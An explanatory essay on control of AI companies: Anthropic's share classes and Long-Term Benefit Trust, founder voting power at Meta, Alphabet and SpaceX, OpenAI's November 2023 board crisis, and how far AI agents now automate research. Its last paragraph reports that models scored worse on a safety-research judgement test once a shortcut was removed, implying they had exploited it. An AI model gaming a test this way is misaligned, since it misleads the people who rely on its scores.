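Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares that divide control between a trust and the founders.

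| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
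| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the Class T share in 2023, at the close of a funding round. The trust is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must pursue a stated goal, whereas most trusts look after money for particular people. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise in steps to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They now elect four of seven.

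The trust has five seats, one of them empty. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have no authority over daily management or strategy.

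In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' Class F share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders use the share to decide general shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to cast it, and a majority usually decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control 50.1% of the vote. It adds that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't one of the seven.

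If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. With seven founders voting yes or no, this can only happen if someone abstains or leaves.

### Could the trust dismiss Dario Amodei?

The trust can dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, only through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Dismissing him takes four votes on a board of seven. If the three directors elected by the founders support him, all four of the trust's directors must vote against him, so he needs the support of only one of them to keep his job.

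The trustees could then replace the director who refused. If they decide by simple majority, three people could start this process. Amodei would find it hard to buy their loyalty, because the trust's rules are meant to keep trustees from having any financial interest in Anthropic. How much they respect him and whether they share his views should therefore matter much more than rewards.

Some critics doubt that the trust could use its power against the company's wishes. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. A paper that Fortune discussed nevertheless rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's.

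The listing seems to have moved this power from outside investors to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders' 50.1% isn't enough to overrule it alone, and the employees would decide whether the trust's choice stood in a dispute over Amodei's job. This would give staff a formal place in the coalition, which is unusual for an American company.

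Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a board normally has to approve a change to the company's charter before shareholders vote on it. If the trustees moved quickly, they might have four directors in place who would refuse to put the change to a vote. Whether that would work depends on whether the founders and employees have a route that avoids the board.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers partly support this, though Stubbs advises the government on national security and Fontaine works in a related field. Trustees with this background would probably find it easier to remove a chief executive for misconduct than for taking a technical risk that he and his researchers considered acceptable.

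### What happens as the founders leave

The founders' share lasts as long as at least three of the seven founders remain. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The employees' Class E shares disappear at the same time.

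Until then, every departure concentrates control. If the number of founders falls from seven to three, the coalition behind the general shareholder vote halves from four to two, without anyone amending a rule or selling a share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes that some decisions need more than a simple majority, so these numbers don't apply to every vote.

Once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's share doesn't expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share is gone.

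Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, treats it as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. This exempts Anthropic from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. Selectorate theorists would expect a chief executive to want an ally there, although the trust can still elect whomever it likes to the four seats it fills.

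### Founders with a majority of the votes

Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares, with ten votes for each founders' share and one for each ordinary voting share. Meta's 2025 proxy statement gives Mark Zuckerberg about 61% of the votes, though he owns only about 13% of the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2024, roughly a quarter each. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has to keep the confidence of a board that Page and Brin can replace if they agree.

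Musk's position is closer to Zuckerberg's. Filings with the US communications regulator before SpaceX's listing put his holding at about 42% of the company's equity and 79% of its votes. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which is less than 5% of its $1.77 trillion valuation. A sale that small would barely dilute him, so he almost certainly still has a majority of the votes. The listing let millions more people buy a share of xAI's business, but it gave them no realistic way to replace Musk.

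Multi-class stock is becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 had more than one class.

The table shows who can remove each chief executive.

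| Company and chief executive | Who chooses the board | Who must agree to a removal | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation | A majority of the company's board, or of the foundation's board, which can replace it | Altman's allies, since most directors sat on both boards in October 2025 |
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Four of seven directors | One of the trust's directors siding with the founders' three; possibly the founders and employees overruling the trust |
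| Alphabet, Sundar Pichai | Page and Brin, if they agree | A majority of the board | Page and Brin, by replacing directors |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, including xAI, Elon Musk | Musk | Musk | Musk |

Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could replace them and have the new board reappoint him, so the dismissal would last only if he accepted it.

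### Why share percentages mislead

An owner with 49.9% of the votes may have no influence, while an owner with 2% may be as powerful as one with 49%. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik (1954) proposed a way to measure this in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Suppose voters support a motion one at a time, in a random order. A voter's power is the proportion of all possible orders in which that voter's support gives the motion enough votes to pass. If three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2%, any two of them make a majority, so each has a third of the power.

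Zuckerberg has all the power at Meta because he holds 61% of the votes, so no motion can pass without him. If a single large holder has a fraction w of the votes, where w is under a half, and all the other holders are small, the large holder's share of the power is w/(1 − w). Zuckerberg would therefore still have about 96% of the power if he held 49% of the votes and millions of small shareholders held the rest. Microsoft's original 27% would give it about 37% of the power if OpenAI's other shareholders were all small and shareholders elected the directors in the normal way. But the foundation appoints the directors, so Microsoft has no power over appointments.

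Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together outvote Alphabet's other shareholders, but if the two founders disagree, the other shareholders decide the outcome of the vote.

The gap between ownership and voting power is wider at Anthropic than at Meta. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each founder, about 1.7 billion in all. At the offer price, that is 9% to 13% of the company, depending on whether the total includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. With their special share, the founders decide every general vote on which they agree, and each founder has a seventh of that power.

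The measure is most useful for Anthropic's board, where the founders elect three of the seven directors, or 43%. If those three always vote together and the trust's four directors vote independently, the founders' group has 60% of the power and each of the trust's directors has 10%. If the trust's four also vote together, they have all the power. Independence and careers in different fields may make the trust's four good directors, but would also make them less likely than a united group to remove a chief executive who has three firm supporters.

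These calculations treat every order of voters as equally likely, but real directors mostly support the chief executive until something goes badly wrong. The figures therefore describe what the rules allow and can't predict how a particular vote would go.

### What does the theory predict for a coalition of one?

Zuckerberg is the only member of his formal coalition, the people whose votes legally decide whether he stays, so a rival has no supporter to tempt away. If the coalition (W) and the real selectorate (S) are both one, the formula from the earlier worked example implies that all the company's resources must go to the coalition. Since Zuckerberg is the whole coalition, he can do what he likes with them.

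Some of the theory's predictions still apply to such a company. The founder needs little from the directors, so he has no reason to overpay them. The loyalty norm no longer works in the usual way, because no rival can take over and exclude anyone. An unhappy senior manager can only leave, so the founder has to match what other employers would pay, not what a rival for the founder's job could promise. Because the founder has discretion over nearly everything, results should depend heavily on his own aims and judgement, as they did under Lee Kuan Yew and Kwame Nkrumah.

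Meta's recent history fits this last prediction. In 2022 its shares lost about 64% of their value while Zuckerberg spent billions of dollars on virtual reality. A chief executive without his voting control might well have lost the job. The shares nearly tripled in 2023, so removing him in 2022 might have been a mistake for shareholders.

The theory also predicts that leaders with tiny coalitions will neglect dividends and share-price growth, but the evidence from share prices doesn't support this. Ritter found that technology companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors accept weak voting rights mainly from companies they are very eager to own, so the figures may only show that promising companies can sell shares with weak voting rights.

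A better explanation is that a founder who owns a lot of stock wants the price to rise anyway. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, Zuckerberg bears about 13 cents of every dollar that Meta wastes. An Anthropic founder bears between one and two cents of every dollar that Anthropic wastes. Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would cut that to about a third of a cent without reducing their votes. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over the controlling share.

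The pledge is admirable, and it suggests that the founders don't mainly want money. But it also removes the usual financial reason to trust a founder with a controlling vote, so shareholders have to rely on the founders' sense of mission and on the trust. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, similarly planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and he dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial.

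### Money and computing power

A majority of the votes doesn't protect a founder who is about to run out of money. Adam Neumann controlled most of the votes at WeWork, an office-rental company, when its planned stock-market listing collapsed in September 2019. A large bank loan depended on the listing, and SoftBank, WeWork's biggest outside investor, wanted him to go. He stepped down within days. Although his formal coalition was only himself, he also needed the support of SoftBank and the banks, which made them part of his de facto coalition.

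By this test, investors matter most at OpenAI. SmartAsset cites reporting that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. The $122 billion it raised in March 2026 is less than half of that, so it will probably need to go back to investors, who could attach conditions, including on who runs the company. Anthropic is more comfortable for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, and $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due within a year. Meta and Alphabet can pay for much of their AI work from advertising, which makes it harder for investors to threaten their founders in this way.

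Anthropic's longer-term commitments are much larger, at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the first version of the filing listed $417 billion in future leases alone. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* names seven suppliers with contracts worth about $637 billion: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda.

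Several of these suppliers are also investors. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, and Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Broadcom and three other technology companies bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Their Class N shares have almost no votes, but these companies could do more damage by withholding chips and data centres than a public shareholder could by voting.

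This doesn't quite put any single supplier in Amodei's de facto coalition. A supplier with a contract can't simply stop supplying Anthropic, and Google or Amazon would destroy the value of its own stake by doing so. With seven suppliers, Anthropic could probably survive the loss of one, though with a painful delay. The group as a whole is essential, but its members compete with each other and would find it hard to act together. They also have little reason so far to want a different chief executive, since the present one buys so much from them.

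SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, both competes with Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Musk has no seat on Anthropic's board, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more to fear from him than from almost any of the company's shareholders.

Employees are harder to classify in selectorate theory. Anthropic's employees have Class E votes and may be able to settle a dispute between the founders and the trust. OpenAI's employees had no vote on who ran the company in 2023, when the board used its full legal authority to dismiss Altman but had to take him back within five days.

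## Why did OpenAI's staff prevail over its board in November 2023?

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four votes made a majority. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back and three of the four had agreed to give up their seats.

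### The five days

In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

Over the weekend, the company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission, according to Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea but recalled that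 the other directors were a lot more supportive. The proposal went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday night the board refused to reinstate Altman and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and would also hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

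On Monday, a letter began to circulate in which staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Counts of the signatures differ mainly because reporters took them at different times. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported over 500 that morning, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported more than 700 by the evening. The highest count, 747 of 770 employees (97%) by the end of the day, comes from people with direct knowledge of the letter, quoted in a Financial Times report that also appeared as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

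Other late counts are 737 and 745, and the last leaked list had 702 names. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The final count was probably between 737 and 747, and at least nine in ten employees signed.

Sutskever was one of them, and he publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The outsiders still held three of the four remaining seats and could lawfully have kept Shear, but they reached a settlement on Tuesday night. The table compares the result with the letter's demands, as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

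| The letter's demand | Settlement, November 2023 | Position in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All the directors resign | Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left; D'Angelo stayed | D'Angelo was still a director |
| New independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd | Taylor and Larry Summers joined | Three more directors joined |
| Altman and Brockman return | Both got their jobs back, but not their board seats | Altman rejoined the board |

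Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened, according to OpenAI. So the staff got the chief executive they wanted, while the old board secured the review and kept Altman and Brockman off the new board for the time being.

### What the directors overlooked

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that removal wasn't feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, which cut the board from nine members to six and the votes needed to remove him from five to four. In selectorate theory, a chief executive benefits from a smaller board, but this assumes that the executive decides who leaves. The departures left Altman with only one dependable ally, and he needed two to block his removal.

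Sutskever wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, but he gave much less thought to the staff, whom he had not expected "to feel strongly either way". In the memo he named several colleagues who could confirm parts of it, but he didn't speak to them before the vote. He also avoided the internet for most of the weekend and at first didn't know about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

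The law firm WilmerHale came to a similar conclusion in its independent review, for which it read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted quickly, had not warned important stakeholders, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company.

The directors had reason to be secretive, but secrecy helped them only with the vote. Sutskever sent the memo in a form that would disappear, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith advise a leader planning a purge to finish before anyone can react, and the same advice applies to people who want to remove a leader. Because of the secrecy, nobody at Microsoft was ready to support a new chief executive, and employees first heard of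 the directors' complaints in a short statement without evidence.

In the 2004 company model, a rival needs a coalition of his own, which fits this case well. The board could dismiss Altman without a popular successor, but it needed one to run the company afterwards. Shear couldn't fill that role, and neither could Murati, who wanted Altman back.

### Were the complaints justified?

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It considered the board's public statement accurate and the decision within the board's powers, but found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI released only a summary of the review, so readers can't check how WilmerHale reached its judgement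 of Altman's conduct.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

In the spring of 2026, a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Murati testified that Altman had told people opposite things and created chaos among the executives, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman acknowledged "misunderstandings" but denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

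The witnesses also had personal interests. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified, and Musk runs a competitor. Still, the people who complained about Altman in court had worked closely with him, and their accounts agree. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he accepted her claims without checking them.

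### Do employees belong in the winning coalition?

OpenAI's employees had no vote, so on paper they were outside both the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W). Selectorate theorists writing about states usually treat such people as the source of the leader's revenue. These subjects can still work less, emigrate or rebel, and a sensible ruler takes this into account.

On that view, the staff's letter threatened the company's resources (R). Shear couldn't tempt anyone with a generous first year, as rivals do in the company model, because most of what made OpenAI valuable would have left for Microsoft before he could spend anything. Shontell thought OpenAI's venture capital investors might lose everything. That risk explains why investors wanted Altman back, even if employees aren't counted as supporters.

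But besides threatening to stop work, the employees were willing to work for Altman and not for Shear, and their letter proposed new directors by name. Workers who strike over pay don't usually choose their employer's chief executive and board. For those few days the staff acted as selectors, and they belonged to the de facto coalition because a chief executive they rejected couldn't have run the company.

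This is true of the staff as a group but not of each employee, since OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of them. Nobody knows how many would have had to leave together to bring down a chief executive, but a few dozen senior researchers might have been enough. W is meant to be a number, but here it would depend on who left and whether they left together. In an ordinary month, when employees have no shared grievance or destination, the number of them in W is probably close to zero.

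The answer greatly changes what the theory predicts. Under the assumptions of the earlier company illustration, a chief executive who needs three directors from a pool of 1,000 must spend about 1.5% of resources to stay in office, while one who needs half of 770 employees must spend about 77%, nearly all of it on things that benefit everyone. So a leader who thinks his job depends on the staff should spread rewards much more widely than one who worries only about the board. OpenAI gave its employees valuable equity, but it would have had to do that anyway to compete for scarce engineers.

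Microsoft's place in the de facto coalition is easier to establish. It supplied OpenAI's computing hardware, had pledged to invest as much as $13 billion, and could act on one person's decision. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said he would support Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or worked at Microsoft. Nadella could put the board under pressure just by making it easy for everyone else to leave OpenAI, without withdrawing anything from the company.

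### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained this kind of power without referring to coalitions. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). He argued that voice is more effective when those who use it could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most may go first, leaving nobody to argue for change.

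For Hirschman, loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and voice their objections first. The loyalty norm in selectorate theory is different because it rests on the fear of losing one's place in the winning coalition.

The letter was voice backed by the threat of exit. When a group of employees quits, its members normally take jobs at different companies. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who joined him, and other competitors were also recruiting. Microsoft's offer was unusual because it let the staff leave together and keep working for the same leader, which made their threat much more believable.

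The staff's threat to quit was never tested. The Irish Times reported that the board was at first prepared to find out how many people would really quit, and after his return Altman said that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee. Some of the 747 would surely have stayed. Moving hundreds of people to Microsoft would also have taken time, which Shear might have used to win some of them over.

Hirschman's account describes the employees' position better than selectorate theory does, because it doesn't require them to have any part in choosing a leader. It explains the directors' decision to give in less well. The outside directors held no equity, so they had little to lose personally from a mass departure, and Toner had apparently said that the company's destruction could serve its mission. They may have given in because they concluded that Altman and most of the staff would carry on the same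 work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control, and that holding out would therefore gain them nothing.

### Why did so many people sign?

The most obvious explanation is money. Employees were about to sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The buyers hadn't yet paid, and Shontell described the deal as almost certain to fail unless Altman returned. If money was the main reason, employees with the most shares to sell should have signed the letter first and recent hires later, which OpenAI could check against its records. About 97% of employees signed, so the signatories probably included many who had little or nothing to sell. The three researchers who resigned on the Friday put their own proceeds at risk, and did so before Microsoft had offered jobs to the staff.

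Personal loyalty to Altman surely moved some people, but a signature doesn't prove it. Sutskever and Murati both signed, even though Sutskever had recently told the outside directors that they should dismiss Altman and Murati had supplied most of Sutskever's evidence. Murati was also texting Altman during the weekend, and when he asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied that it was "very bad", according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

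The letter is mostly about the board. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that it calls the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and complains that they replaced Murati within two days, against the company's interests. The letter also objects that they hadn't clearly explained Altman's dismissal. If the board's silence was decisive, many fewer people would have signed had the memo been published that weekend. Its contents came out only much later, so nobody can tell how many people they would have persuaded.

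Some employees may have signed because they felt they had to. Colleagues could see who had signed, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Shontell had also heard that one of the venture capital firms helped draft the letter. Staff also put increasing pressure on Sutskever to change sides. A secret ballot on Altman's return would have been the best test of this explanation.

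Later departures give some indirect evidence that signing reflected a real wish to stay at an OpenAI run by Altman. By the end of September 2024, at least 24 of the first 505 signatories had left the company (about 5%), as had at least 13 of the next 197 (7%). If most of the later signatories had been reluctant, one might expect many more of them to have left, and the difference between 5% and 7% is too small to mean much. Of the 68 or so employees who hadn't signed by the last leak, at least 19 had left (28%), many of whom had worked on the safety of future AI systems. These counts are incomplete, though, and some non-signers may have been away that weekend.

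Another explanation helps account for Sutskever's signature. Once most of the staff seemed ready to leave, anyone who stayed could expect to work for a company with few researchers and shares worth very little, so even employees who agreed with the board had good reason to sign. Each new signature made collapse more likely and gave the next person a stronger reason to sign. CTech reports Sutskever's testimony that he reversed his position because he felt the company would otherwise be destroyed.

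This makes the letter a poor measure of Altman's popularity, because 747 signatures could have grown out of a few hundred firm supporters. It also means timing mattered a great deal. If the directors had won over Murati and a few other senior people before the vote, and had given the staff some evidence on the Friday, fewer employees might have expected a collapse. Murati had already given Sutskever much of his evidence, so this approach had some chance of working.

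### The cost of leaving

Selectorate theory predicts that leaders will tie rewards to loyalty, and OpenAI did this with departing staff. In May 2024 the press revealed that the company had asked them to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Its exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. At most companies, people keep their vested equity when they resign.

Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, but some critics didn't believe him. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the terms.

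In the company model, insiders stay loyal because outsiders get less. An employee with millions of dollars in vested shares loses only future pay by leaving, so the gap between insiders and outsiders is fairly small. If the company can cancel those shares, the gap becomes much larger without the company paying anyone more. By Hirschman's account, the terms that allowed this also restricted voice, since people who leave an organisation are often the most willing to describe its faults.

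The theory explains less well why OpenAI would want to influence people who had already left, since they had no support to withdraw. But former employees have information that could change the minds of current employees, investors or regulators. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a letter, published in June 2024, in which a group of current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about risks.

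It isn't clear how many staff knew about the equity terms in November 2023. If the terms already applied to them, the board could have threatened to cancel the shares of anyone who left for Microsoft, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Such a threat wouldn't have worked on everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

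## How much do AI companies still depend on their staff?

OpenAI's staff prevailed in November 2023 partly because the company would have been worth little without them. Agents, AI models that can run code and work on a task for hours, now write most of Anthropic's code and finish nearly half of the shorter research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. This makes individual employees easier to replace, but neither company can yet do without its staff as a group. Employees produce research, run and secure the systems, and know enough to object when something is wrong. Agents are taking over these roles at very different speeds.

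### How the companies measure AI's share of the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, so the true share may be a little higher. By September Claude was writing 90% of contributions, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which summarizes the company's prospectus.

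AI can write 90% of a company's code while doing much less than 90% of the work. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The prospectus puts the third-quarter figure at 45 times. Some of the jump may come from using the average engineer instead of the typical one, since a few people running many agents would raise the average. Even so, it is hard to believe that useful work per engineer grew more than fivefold in three months. Revenue, a very rough check, grew by 45% that quarter, according to Mowshowitz.

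In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

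To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, as described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate copies of Claude rated how much of the work Anthropic's AI was doing.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.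 An agent can run all night on a task that a person would have dropped after ten minutes.

The success rates are more informative. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out. If researchers have learned to delegate only what agents do well, the rates would rise even if the agents had not improved.

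### What outsiders make of these figures

All these numbers come from companies that have an interest in them. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making automated AI development the core of the business plan. But a company worried about regulation might prefer to understate the numbers, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the research-automation part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

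Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's newest model, Mythos Preview, as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was probably somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate such gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical, and argues that a gain of that size would be a reason to expect very powerful AI much sooner.

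Faster staff also don't necessarily mean faster progress. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document Anthropic issued with that model in September, finds no sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress. One reason may be that the slowest step limits the whole process. Anthropic writes that human code review became a bottleneck once agents were producing large amounts of code.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that don't depend on asking staff how productive they feel. One is the capital share of spending on AI research, meaning the share that goes on things like computing power rather than people. This is probably a better guide to who holds power in a company than a count of lines of code, though the share could also rise because chips became more expensive.

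### Producing research

AI agents are now very good at running experiments that someone else has defined. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up a small AI training program without breaking it. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

A more open-ended test, also from April, concerned whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written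 the scoring rules.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without such a clear target. They gave the agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on rivals to their own work. But the agents failed in judgement, which the companies also describe as a weakness of their agents.

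Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement by collecting 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking its models for a better next step. In April its best model beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, according to a Claude judge that could see how the session ended. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had already made a good choice, models did better only about 20% of the time.

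Another Anthropic test, TASTE, scores models' judgement about AI safety research. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that once a shortcut is removed, newer models do worse than older ones, and some do worse than chance. Guessing would score about chance, so he suggests the models may have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers.

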